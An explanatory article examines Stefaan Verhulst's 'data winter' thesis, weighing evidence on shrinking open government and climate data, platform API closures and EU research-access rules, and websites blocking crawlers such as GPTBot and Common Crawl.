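# Stefaan Verhulst's "data winter": his warnings about shrinking access to data

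## What does Verhulst mean by a "data winter"?

"Data winter" is Stefaan Verhulst's name for a period in which the world produces more and more data while researchers, officials and charities can access less of it. Verhulst co-founded The GovLab, a research group in New York, and The Data Tank, a Brussels organisation that works on reusing data for the common good. He has campaigned for access to data for a decade. In 2015 he introduced the idea of the data collaborative, a partnership (usually between companies and public bodies) that makes private data available for a public purpose. He has since argued that organisations should employ data stewards to arrange such sharing.

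### Open data, reuse, APIs and crawlers

Open data is the simplest case. In its *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counts data as open if it is machine-readable and free for anyone to use for any purpose, with at most a few conditions such as crediting the source. European Union law requires some government data to be open. According to the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu (2025), the rules cover six "high-value" categories, including statistics, company ownership and weather data.

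Data reuse is a broader idea that means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. People type flu symptoms into a search engine because they feel ill, and a health agency could use the same searches to spot an outbreak early. But the search company holds the data, so the agency can use it only if the company agrees.

Outsiders usually get data from a website or platform through an API or a crawler. An API (application programming interface) is an official channel through which a researcher's program requests data and the platform returns the matching records. The platform decides who may connect, how much they may take and what they pay. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, which is called scraping. A site can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may visit, but compliance is voluntary.

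### From "may be entering" to "now witnessing"

In his essay *Are we entering a Data Winter?*, published on 19 February 2024, Verhulst warned that "we may be entering a prolonged data winter" unless advocates did more that year. He pointed to three trends: researchers were losing access to social media data, climate data was coming under private control, and governments were doing less on open data policy.

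A month later, in *The Need for Climate Data Stewardship* (2024), Verhulst dropped the "may" and called the winter "impending". He came close to defining it, as "a period of decreased funding for and access to data", marked by restrictive social media platforms, inaction by legislators and policymakers, and the effective privatisation of data. On 5 April, he called it "emerging" in an answer for the website data.org headed *You have pointed to the risks of a "data winter"* (2024).

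By March 2025 he had a slide deck of evidence, which he showed at the EU Open Data Days under the title *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (2025). The winter was now "approaching". He numbered his exhibits 1 to 8, though there is no number 4, and they range widely:

- access to platform data
- access to climate data
- "generative AI-nxiety", or publishers' fear of AI companies
- access to training data
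- the closure of the public web
- the Open Data Barometer, a survey of governments
- government websites that had gone offline

Four weeks later, he told the writer Akash Kapur in *A Q&A with Stefaan Verhulst* (2025) that he believed "we are already in" a data winter. He blamed this on the concentration of data in a few companies, messy and unstandardised records, weak incentives to share, laws that discourage sharing, and neglected public data programmes.

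Verhulst and The GovLab have described the data winter with varying certainty. In *The Emergence of a Data Winter*, published in November 2025, Verhulst wrote "We are entering a data winter". The GovLab's (2026) write-up of a webinar he moderated on 8 January 2026 was more tentative, saying that the world "may also be entering" one. Two days after the webinar, *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (2026) described the winter as "emerging". In March, Verhulst wrote that "we're now witnessing" it in *Legitimate data access will determine whether European science has a bright or bleak future* (2026), a commentary for the think tank CEPS.

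So Verhulst has said both that the data winter has begun and that it has not. It is hard to tell which is right, partly because he sets no threshold in either the interview or the CEPS commentary, such as a date, a share of datasets lost, or a given fall in some measure of access. "Data winter" works as a name for a trend, and it has caught on as one. The second edition of the Global Data Barometer, a comparative study of 43 countries, credits Verhulst with the term in its opening lines.

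### A shortage of routes

Verhulst's diagnosis has changed. In the interview with Kapur, he described a move from abundance to scarcity. In January 2026, he wrote that the winter is "not simply a matter of scarcity" and that the supply of "legitimate and trusted pathways" for reuse is shrinking.

He distinguishes several ways a pathway can be missing. Data may be technically available but out of practical reach. A holder may be legally allowed to share data but have no institutional means of doing so. Or the public may regard a use as illegitimate even if the law allows it. The flu searches illustrate all of these. The records still exist in enormous quantity, but a health agency that requests them may get nothing because no one at the company has the job of answering, because the company's lawyers can't tell whether privacy law permits an answer, or because users would be furious to learn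 of it.

This account is better than the earlier one, since the world plainly has no general scarcity of data, but it is harder to test. The number of datasets on government portals can rise while usable routes to data disappear, so Verhulst could fairly object that any rising count measures the wrong thing. The same objection would apply when he cites falling counts as evidence.

### The eight forces

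The November 2025 paper has his longest list of causes. Verhulst names eight "interrelated forces". The names are his, and most of them are easy to fill in from his other writing or from events:

- Government open data cutbacks: agencies publish less, or stop maintaining what they have published, and data that was free to everyone goes stale or vanishes.
- A shift in institutional priorities toward risk aversion. An official who releases data may get the blame for a privacy breach, and hardly anyone gets blamed for research that never happened, so the safe answer to a request is no. Verhulst's phrase for the neglected side of this, in the interview with Kapur, is "missed use".
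- Data hoarding induced by generative AI. Once a holder sees that AI companies will copy its material, or pay for it, giving it away looks foolish, and researchers lose access along with the AI companies.
- Research data lockdowns, in which scientific datasets become restricted or disappear, so that other scientists can neither check old results nor build on them.
- Scarcity of high-quality training data. As AI developers compete for good material its price rises, and universities and small organisations cannot pay.
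- Substitution by synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates to stand in for real records. A holder who can offer the imitation has less reason to release the original. There is a quality problem as well: *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article on a Harvard law journal's site, describes how models that developers train repeatedly on model output can decay into gibberish.
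- Geopolitical fragmentation. States stop data at the border. Susan Ariel Aaronson, who studies data governance, gave an example at the webinar that The GovLab hosted: in 2024 the United States set its first explicit limits on sending certain sensitive personal data abroad, to six countries.
- Private-sector closure, where companies treat their data as a competitive asset and shut or price the channels through which outsiders used to reach it. Social media platforms are the best-known case.

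Verhulst calls the eight forces interrelated, and they overlap enough that they shouldn't be counted as eight separate pieces of evidence. Some are events (a lockdown, a cutback) and others are motives for events (risk aversion, hoarding). Reddit's decision to sell access to its data, which Verhulst showed in his March 2025 slides, was both hoarding in response to AI and private-sector closure, and it presumably made training data scarcer too. Synthetic data fits the list least well, because its main danger is that researchers end up with bad data rather than none.

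Two of the trends concern public data, where other people have been counting for years.

### Government data: an old quotation and a rising index

As evidence that governments are retreating from open data, Verhulst's slides quote the Open Data Barometer, which reads in part: "governments are slowing and stalling in their commitment to open data". The quotation refers to "this year's Barometer", but the slide gives no date. It comes from the survey's fourth edition, the Web Foundation's *Global Report*. The foundation's *Open Data Barometer* (2017) announcement dates the launch to 23 May 2017, nearly eight years before the talk.

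For the fourth edition of the report, the Web Foundation assessed 15 kinds of dataset, such as budgets and land registries, in 115 countries. Of these 1,725 datasets, only 7% were fully open, compared with 7% in the first edition and 10% in the second and third. Over the four editions, the machine-readable share rose from 37% to 53%, and the share with an open licence rose from 12% to 26%. The number of countries also grew, which may have affected all these figures. The report also mentions that a new US administration (Trump's first) had removed key datasets from its websites.

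The survey therefore shows that progress had stalled at a very low level in 2017, but it can't show that access got worse after 2024. It also calls the "winter" metaphor into question, because the term implies an earlier period of wide access, and 93% of important government datasets were not fully open at the time of the survey.

More recent figures mostly show improvement. The OECD average for open government data rose from 0.48 in the 2023 edition of its index to 0.53 in the 2025 edition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accessibility rose most, from 0.59 to 0.67, while government support for reuse rose from 0.37 to 0.40. Some countries' scores fell, notably Canada's (0.60 to 0.48) and Sweden's (0.66 to 0.61). The EU's own yearly measure of open data "maturity" was 46% in 2015 and 83% in 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *A decade of progress* (2024). The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, another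 EU site, gives 86% for 2025.

Such indices have limits that matter for Verhulst's argument. The OECD scores what governments do to make data available and encourage its use, but not the effects. In the same paper, the OECD reports a "notable stagnation" in open data, because the availability of the most valuable datasets had barely improved. The Global Data Barometer also found that many former champions of open data were struggling to keep up their efforts. They had laws in place but too little money or staff to support them, which seems similar to the missing pathways Verhulst describes.

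The bigger limit is that the OECD figures contain no data for the United States and stop on 31 December 2024, just before Donald Trump's second term began. Since then, researchers have raced to copy US-hosted datasets on public health, climate and diversity before they could disappear, according to Times Higher Education's *Europe must do more to protect data under Trump, ERC head says* (2025). In that article, Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, spoke of data disappearing and databases being stopped, and called the position of such data "very precarious". This recent evidence is the best support Verhulst has for a government retreat, but it includes no reliable count of the losses, so nobody can say whether they outweigh the slow gains elsewhere. A single federal database that the whole world uses could still matter more than several points on an index.

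### Weather measurements

The climate evidence is stronger, and it comes from climate scientists with no stake in the term "data winter". In *Climate data for climate action*, Büntgen, Trnka and colleagues (2025) plotted how many monthly weather-station recordings reached Berkeley Earth, a group that compiles temperature records, each year from 1750 to 2023. They left out 2024 because late reporting would have exaggerated the decline. The worldwide number of freely available measurements has been falling for about a decade, even as the total volume of climate data grows rapidly. In Asia, the fall began when the Soviet Union collapsed in the early 1990s. In North America, which has far more recordings than any other continent, a substantial drop began in 2011. They give no percentages.

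This series of measurements is a real example of Verhulst's paradox, in which there is more data overall but less of a particular kind that anyone may use. But the series counts only what reaches one compiler, so it can't distinguish between a station that closed for lack of money, one whose owner now charges and one that stopped sending reports. Büntgen and colleagues say the decline has several causes. They complain of unjustified fees for research data, long waits for permits and the isolation of Russia, which holds more than half of the Arctic and sub-Arctic land and sea that researchers need to observe. Fees would fit Verhulst's charge that climate data is being privatised, but the chart can't show how much of the decline they explain. It is also hard to explain the decline mainly by AI, because it started long before generative AI gave anyone a reason to hoard data. The EU, meanwhile,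 is moving towards open access, since its rules on high-value data require member states to give weather data away.

### How well does the comparison with AI winters hold?

Verhulst borrowed the name from the "AI winters", which the first essay describes as periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fell. Researchers still had ideas and wanted to work, but their backers had lost faith and stopped paying.

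An AI winter ends when money and enthusiasm return, but on Verhulst's account, more money and enthusiasm for data would mostly deepen the data winter by giving companies and websites still more reason to restrict access. Interest in data has never been higher, and that is a large part of why holders restrict it. In January 2026 Verhulst listed the race to train AI systems among the causes, and *AI Summer, Data Winter* (2026), his essay, describes surging investment in AI alongside a deepening data winter.

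The comparison with AI winters does fit public data. Open data portals and weather stations cost money to run, and few people notice when their budgets shrink, so they decline slowly, as AI laboratories once did. Verhulst's March 2024 definition, which includes "decreased funding", suits this case well. His November 2025 paper uses a term that fits private data better, "enclosure", after the fencing of common land. Landowners fenced off fields because the fields had become valuable. The remedies also differ, since neglected public sources need funding, while companies need a reason or an obligation to share a valuable asset.

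### Sundwall's counter-trend

At the January 2026 webinar, Jed Sundwall, who runs the non-profit Radiant Earth, described a more hopeful trend. According to The GovLab, he said that falling prices for satellites, sensors and computing now let small non-profits and research institutes collect data that only states could once afford. His examples were Common Space, a non-profit founded in 2025 to launch a satellite for humanitarian work; MethaneSAT, the Environmental Defense Fund's satellite for tracking methane; and a three-dimensional map of the world's buildings from a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich. He said AI can also help by condensing satellite images into much smaller files called embeddings, which people without large computers can store and search, though he wondered how reliable these are.

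This is an objection to any claim that access must keep shrinking. If a government withholds its images, someone else may now be able to take their own. How much this helps depends on the data. A satellite can photograph a flooded town for an aid agency that no state would have given images to, but it can't recover what people wrote on a social network. It can only partly replace a thermometer in Siberia because, as Büntgen and colleagues point out, remote sensing lacks the resolution in space and time to fully replace measurements on the ground.

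Sundwall did not present the newcomers as replacements for governments. He expects data on this scale to need new institutions that are neither purely governmental nor purely private. He also wants people to ask several questions before they call a dataset "open", including who will pay to maintain it.

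## How far have platforms closed their data to researchers?

Private-sector closure is the easiest of Verhulst's eight forces to check. In an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he writes that Twitter (now X), Meta and Reddit once offered public APIs for research but "have closed or heavily monetized access". He says this has put academics, civil society groups and smaller businesses at a disadvantage.

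Verhulst is right about X. He is mostly right about Meta, although Meta never offered researchers as much as Twitter did. The case against Reddit is weaker. Small organisations outside the United States and Europe probably lost the most, since they can't afford X's prices or manage the paperwork Meta requires.

### X

Twitter was unusually open for a social network, even when researchers had better access to platform data. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, describes the free data channels Twitter ran from 2006 onwards. One let researchers collect live posts on any subject, as long as these made up less than 1% of all posts on Twitter at that moment. Another returned an account's last 3,200 posts. The last and best channel, the Academic API, searched the full archive and could produce a nearly complete sample on a wide range of topics, apart from posts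 that users had since deleted.

X, then called Twitter, ended free academic access in February 2023. After that, its top tier was an enterprise plan that cost $42,500 a month, according to *The Data Transparency Crisis*, a report from NetLab UFRJ, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. It also sold flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, with tight limits, until it switched to pay-per-use pricing in April 2026, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026).

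X now charges half a cent for each post that a program reads and one cent for each user profile. For a university group, the sums look like this:

| Data collected | Cost before February 2023 | Cost now |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 posts | nothing | $50 |
| 1 million posts | nothing | $5,000 |
| 1 million posts and 300,000 author profiles | nothing | $8,000 |
| 14.5 million posts | nothing | $72,500 |

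The last row is NetLab's example, the volume of data behind a well-known 2018 study of how true and false news spreads on Twitter. NetLab says the pay-per-use plan's cap of 2 million posts a month would make such a study impossible. X has since raised the cap to 3 million, so a team with $72,500 could finish in five months. X also charges again for a post that a program fetches on another day. Researchers who study propaganda or content moderation often need to go back later to see which posts have vanished. A group that spent $5,000 and does this a month later would pay most of that again.

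X now charges a high price for access but hasn't closed it. Critics still quote a figure of $42,000 a month, which now overstates the cost of a medium-sized study. A well-funded laboratory can afford $5,000, though a doctoral student usually can't. Small samples have become cheaper this year, since 10,000 posts now cost less than the old $200 plan.

### Reddit

Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023. Its dispute is mainly with AI companies. NetLab describes both Reddit and X as resisting outsiders who train models on what the platforms call "proprietary data" without paying for it. Reddit still offers free access for non-commercial academic research, but it decides who gets that access. "Heavily monetized" describes Reddit's treatment of commercial users better than its treatment of academics.

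### Meta and the clean room

Facebook restricted its feed of public posts to a limited set of media publishers, according to Bastos. Researchers relied instead on CrowdTangle, a tool from a company that Meta bought in 2016. It let academics and journalists download posts in bulk from selected public Facebook pages and groups and from public Instagram profiles. Fact-checkers used it to follow rumours in real time during local elections.

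Meta shut CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, opened fully to approved applicants that November, so most researchers had neither tool for the last stretch of the US presidential campaign. The library also covers Threads, Meta's rival to X, which CrowdTangle did not. The big difference is that the data stays on servers that Meta controls. Bruns and Vodden (2026), in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*, explain how such a "clean room" works:

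1. The researcher applies to the platform and waits for approval.
2. Once approved, they log on to a remote computer that has no connection to the open web.
3. They write code there, in Python or R, to search the platform's database and analyse the results.
4. They take out summary statistics, or at most a small subset of the posts.

With an ordinary API, researchers copy the data to their own machines and the platform has to trust them with it. A clean room removes the need for trust but rules out a lot of ordinary research. It excludes anyone who can't write code, which hurts media studies and political communication, the fields that produce much of the most critical work on platforms. Researchers usually can't export a few hundred posts, label them by hand and import the labels. They can't send posts to a commercial language model for labelling either. They also can't combine Facebook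 posts with posts from another platform's clean room, so anyone tracing a rumour across both can compare only the final totals.

Meta's current version also deletes everything in a researcher's working folder on the first of each month. Bruns and Vodden call this version a vast improvement on its very slow predecessor, but say the deletions severely obstruct long-running studies.

### What the closures cost

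Twitter's free API supported more than 17,500 academic papers between 2020 and 2023, according to *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Samuel, 2025). That figure shows how much researchers used the API but not how much research has disappeared since, because some of them will have paid for access, moved to another platform or found another question.

Samuel also reports a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access. Of the 91 independent technology researchers who responded, from six continents, about 6 in 10 said they struggled to get the basic data they need, 7 in 10 reported concerns about their safety, and nearly 9 in 10 named funding as their biggest challenge. The sample is small, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. The survey also gives no figure from before 2023 for comparison.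 The funding result complicates Verhulst's story, since even a free API would leave most of these researchers short of money. But a price of $5,000 matters much more to people who have just lost a grant.

An earlier study by the same coalition, which Reuters requested in 2023, found that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Most cited fear of a lawsuit. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that published reports on hate speech on the platform, and a judge later dismissed the case. Even researchers who can afford the data may find it too risky to use.

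Civil society groups describe the sharpest losses. Faust and Arnaudo (2025), in *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, draw on an unpublished survey they ran at the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad. It had only 28 responses, but they came from every region of the world. Three quarters of respondents said research on platforms had become harder, largely because platforms had withdrawn tools or imposed high fees. Over 85% said X had harmed their work, and 75% said Facebook had. Faust and Arnaudo do not include Reddit in their list of platforms.

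At a civic technology group in Iraq, ten employees had used CrowdTangle, and Meta approved one of them for the Content Library. Applicants need a formal proposal with a fixed research question and approval from an ethics board, which most charities, unlike universities, don't have. Fact-checkers monitoring an election can't fix a research question in advance because they don't yet know which rumours will spread.

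Platforms made some advertising data public while they were restricting access to users' posts. Google, Meta and Twitter were among the first to build public libraries of the adverts they carry, partly to avoid regulation after the scandals over the 2016 US election. NetLab finds these libraries inadequate because records are often incomplete and advertisers decide whether to label an advert as political.

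### Why the platforms did it

The platforms' official reason is privacy. Facebook and Twitter cut back what their APIs offered after the scandal broke in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited personal data obtained through Facebook's API. These cuts came years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started the closures. Bruns and Vodden agree that the privacy worry is valid, because a platform has no real control over a dataset once a researcher has downloaded it. But they say that harm from academics sharing data is exceptionally rare and that platforms have exaggerated the danger.

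Privacy can explain why a platform would limit researchers to a clean room, but not why X charges for access. The European Commission pointed out that the access X gave researchers matched a plan open to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. If X can safely sell the posts to any customer, it is hard to see why giving them to a university would be dangerous.

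Money explains more of the platforms' decisions to restrict access. Faust and Arnaudo, who worked with platforms' tools for years, think companies see research access as a cost that brings them little except embarrassing findings. AI then added the motive for hoarding data that Verhulst describes, because AI companies can also use access built for sociologists to collect training data.

Maayan Perel, Ohad Somech and Niva Elkin-Koren studied the terms of use of 279 platforms. According to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Data enclosure by digital platforms*, they found that privacy regulation had helped platforms limit outsiders' access while expanding their own freedom to use personal data and share it with partners. Terms of use show what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. Complying with privacy law would require a platform to restrict outsiders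 to some extent, but not to widen its own rights, so the study weakens the argument that platforms restrict access to protect privacy. It also supports Verhulst's use of the word "enclosure".

### Article 40: a legal right to data

The main attempt to reverse this is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. They must give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. The law creates separate routes for public and non-public data.

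Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply directly to platforms for public data. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only the data their research needs. They don't have to work at a university or live in the EU.

The route to non-public data opened fully in October 2025 and is only for "vetted researchers", who must also belong to a research organisation. A request goes through four steps:

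1. The researcher applies through an EU website, the DSA Data Access Portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, asks for a detailed application that shows how the researcher meets each condition.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, examines the application. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which forwards the file to the one where the platform has its EU base. For X, Meta and TikTok that is Ireland.
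3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The platform provides the data through an API or a secure processing environment, along with documentation of how the data is structured. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator, describes these duties.

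"Secure processing environment" is another term for a clean room, so a researcher who gains the right to access data may still face many of the limits that Bruns and Vodden describe.

By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received only 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Almost seven months after it opened, the route had produced no reported successes.

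### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

Regulators have achieved more on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling, who both work for organisations that help researchers claim access, reviewed the decision after US lawmakers published it. For the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. X told the Commission that three employees handled the requests, all part-time. The Commission also ruled that X may not charge researchers who qualify under Article 40, or use its terms to forbid them from scraping public posts.

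In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised free access, faster screening and new terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape. If it keeps the promise, these researchers will pay nothing for a million posts, which now cost $5,000. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then check them. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. X is also fighting the fine in court, and the US government is joining the case on its side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

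The cases against Meta and TikTok have moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that both had breached their duty to give researchers public data. Their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, as SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) explains. Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases, but not the complaint about researchers' data. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising. Meta's came on 30 November 2026 and cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A final finding against either company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

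*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms in August 2026, which brings Reddit under Article 40 too. But the law covers only risks in the EU. A researcher in Kampala may use it to study a campaign that also targets European voters, but not a purely Ugandan election, so the law gives the least help to the groups that lost most from the closures.

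Britain has no working equivalent yet. A taskforce funded by a public research programme concluded in September 2026 that researchers there still face "significant barriers" (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), by the taskforce report's lead author, gives an example of what is at stake. In August, Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits for American teenagers, and British ministers expect similar protections. Without data from the platform, outsiders will struggle to tell whether these protections work.

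### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Article 40 leaves researchers to argue over each request. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) proposes a standard minimum instead. An expert group that included two former CrowdTangle staff drew it up and published it in November 2025. Platforms would open four categories of "high-influence" public data:

- posts that reach very large audiences
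- the accounts of governments, parties and politicians
- the accounts of celebrities, journalists and other notable people
- business accounts and paid promotion

A post would count as widely seen if it had 10,000 unique views, listens or downloads, or ranked in the top 2% of weekly views in its country or language. Faust and Arnaudo, who helped shape the framework, say the second test is meant to make the rules work in small countries and scattered diasporas too.

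Platforms would provide a regularly updated API or archive and answer requests for tailored datasets. They would also let researchers collect data themselves, including by scraping. Without collecting their own data, researchers can't check whether the data a platform supplies is complete.

The proposal raises fewer privacy concerns than the old APIs did, because a president's announcement needs less protection than a family photo. But it leaves out most of what ordinary people post. It would serve a fact-checker in Iraq well, but would be of little use to someone studying how teenagers talk about self-harm among a few dozen followers. The institute calls its list "a floor, not a ceiling", and it cannot make any platform adopt it.

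## Why are websites shutting out crawlers, and who loses access?

A platform can close its API and leave its pages up for ordinary visitors. Most websites never had an API, and a crawler can copy anything on them that a person can read. An owner who wants to stop an AI company has to tell that company's crawler apart from everyone else's, and most ways of doing that are crude.

In *The Weaponisation of Openness?*, an essay from October 2025, Verhulst explains why website owners want to shut out crawlers. Campaigners persuaded governments, scientists and archivists to put material online for the public good. AI companies then harvested it to train models that a few corporations control. The people who had shared it felt exploited, and many now restrict it for everybody. Verhulst calls this mood "generative AI-nxiety", though his essay for CEPA credits the phrase to "some". He thinks the reaction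 is understandable, but says it has led news organisations and universities to block crawlers and restrict even repositories that hold nothing sensitive.

This account applies better to university repositories than to newspapers. Newspapers let people read articles in exchange for subscribing or seeing adverts, and never gave their work away in the sense that open-data campaigners meant. News sites have done much of the blocking, so a good part of the closure Verhulst describes is a commercial dispute over material that was only ever partly open.

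### How a site turns a crawler away

The cheapest method is a robots.txt file. This one stops a single company:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, and the slash stands for the whole site. Google, the Internet Archive and a sociologist's home-made crawler may carry on as before. Changing one line shuts them out too:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
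```

The asterisk means every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere. A rule against CCBot names only one crawler, like the first example, but its effect is closer to that of the second. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. AI developers train on this collection, but *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 10,000 research articles also cite it.

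The underlying problem is that robots.txt specifies which crawlers may visit a site, but not how they may use its content. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, points out that a site can't use the file to permit search indexing while refusing AI training. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so blocking a bot to prevent training may also remove a site from search results. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, introduced a partial fix in 2025 that lets site owners add the line "search=yes, ai-train=no".

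A crawler can ignore the file. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites research by Kim and colleagues that found crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. The file has some legal force in the European Union. Lawenda explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) that the EU copyright directive lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs. The directive also gives universities a separate right to mine text for scientific research. An opt-out can't cancel that right, but the right is of little use if the server refuses the connection.

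Websites have four other ways to restrict crawlers:

- **Terms of service** can say exactly which uses the owner forbids, and a court may enforce them. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers take no notice of them.
- **Logins and paywalls** stop any program without an account, which includes most archives.
- **Network blocking** refuses the connection before the crawler reaches the page. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), has asked the owners of new domains since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers this way. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, judged such blockers stronger than robots.txt but found that few sites used them.
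- **Paid licences** reopen the door for those who can afford it.

Some large publishers have reversed the usual rule that a crawler may enter a site unless its owner objects. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list. Such a list can include a university, but only if someone there asks and the publisher responds.

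### How much of the web has closed?

The best-known measurement is the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, a volunteer group called the Data Provenance Initiative. They examined the websites that supplied three public collections of training text (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). One sample held the roughly 3,950 domains that supplied the most text, and another held 10,000 chosen at random. For each domain, they retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

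In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the tracked crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the biggest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which is good evidence for the first half of Verhulst's chain. Terms of service restricted a much larger share, about 45% of C4.

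These numbers count sites that blocked only OpenAI as restricted, so the breakdown by crawler is a better guide to who lost access. Among C4's biggest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Common Crawl, 3.2% for the Internet Archive and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. So in 2024 most owners who blocked crawlers were still targeting AI companies, and Common Crawl lost the most access among the non-profits.

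Later counts suggest this has continued. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers a million of the most popular sites as of September 2025. Of these, 9.5% disallowed Common Crawl, while 4.0% disallowed Google's search crawler.

In the newest count, from October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, both popular and obscure. He found that very few opt out of AI training, from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Because Lawenda counted sites and the 2024 audit mostly counted text, comparing them can't show whether closure has grown or shrunk since.

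Lawenda also asked who had written each opt-out. About three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one company, the shop-building service Shoptet, which seems to have switched them on for its customers between early August and mid-September 2026. Without that default, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. When a service leaves the choice to its customers, at most 2.1% of them opt out. An opt-out set by default doesn't show that the shop's owner feels "generative AI-nxiety", though someone at Shoptet may. The Shoptet setting forbids training but permits search, so it does researchers little harm.

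Rules that name particular crawlers do more damage. Among sites that use them to opt out, between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) also block Common Crawl. Lawenda could measure part of the effect in Slovakia, because the country's registry publishes a full list of domains. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in its records, and a researcher who relied on those records would miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Studies based on Common Crawl's data will therefore underestimate how much of the web is closing to crawlers.

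The gap also affects what researchers can learn about news. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) studied 9,611 news and media publishers and found that 47% of outlets with a high rating for factual accuracy restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with a low rating. A collection built by a crawler that obeys these restrictions will tend to hold too much misinformation and too little of the reporting that corrects it. Zhu also found that higher-rated publishers often blocked a company's training crawler but admitted its search crawler. After Cloudflare released a one-click blocking tool in July 2024, restrictions on search crawlers caught up with those on training crawlers.

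### Repositories and archives

Open repositories, which hold free copies of research papers and digitised collections, are the clearest case of Verhulst's chain. Their usual problem is that crawlers overload their servers. Amell (2025) describes bots that take every connection a server offers, disguise their identity and get stuck in loops requesting links that don't work. In April 2025 the Coalition of Open Access Repositories published a survey of 66 repositories worldwide. Over 90% had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and some had slowed down or gone offline. That June Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, which works with museums and libraries, published a similar survey of 43 institutions, 39 of which had seen surges in traffic. Institutions with a bot problem are more likely to answer a survey about bots, so the true share is probably lower. Respondents also had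 trouble proving who sent the bots, since many bots hide their names.

Because many of these bots ignore robots.txt, repositories turn to network blocking. According to the coalition's report, these defences also impede human readers and harmless programs. Amell gives the example of MIT Press, one of the best open-access publishers, which wanted to share its work. The Internet Archive could no longer save its pages because Cloudflare's defence against other bots blocked the Archive too.

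News publishers have deliberately blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. The 2024 audit got its old robots.txt files from the Archive. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 news sites that disallow at least one of the Archive's crawlers, up from 241 in January. Part of the rise is because they added crawlers to their list and checked more sites by hand. About 80% of the sites counted in January belonged to one company, USA Today Co. Some of the blocks may have no effect, because they name a crawler that the Archive says it doesn't use.

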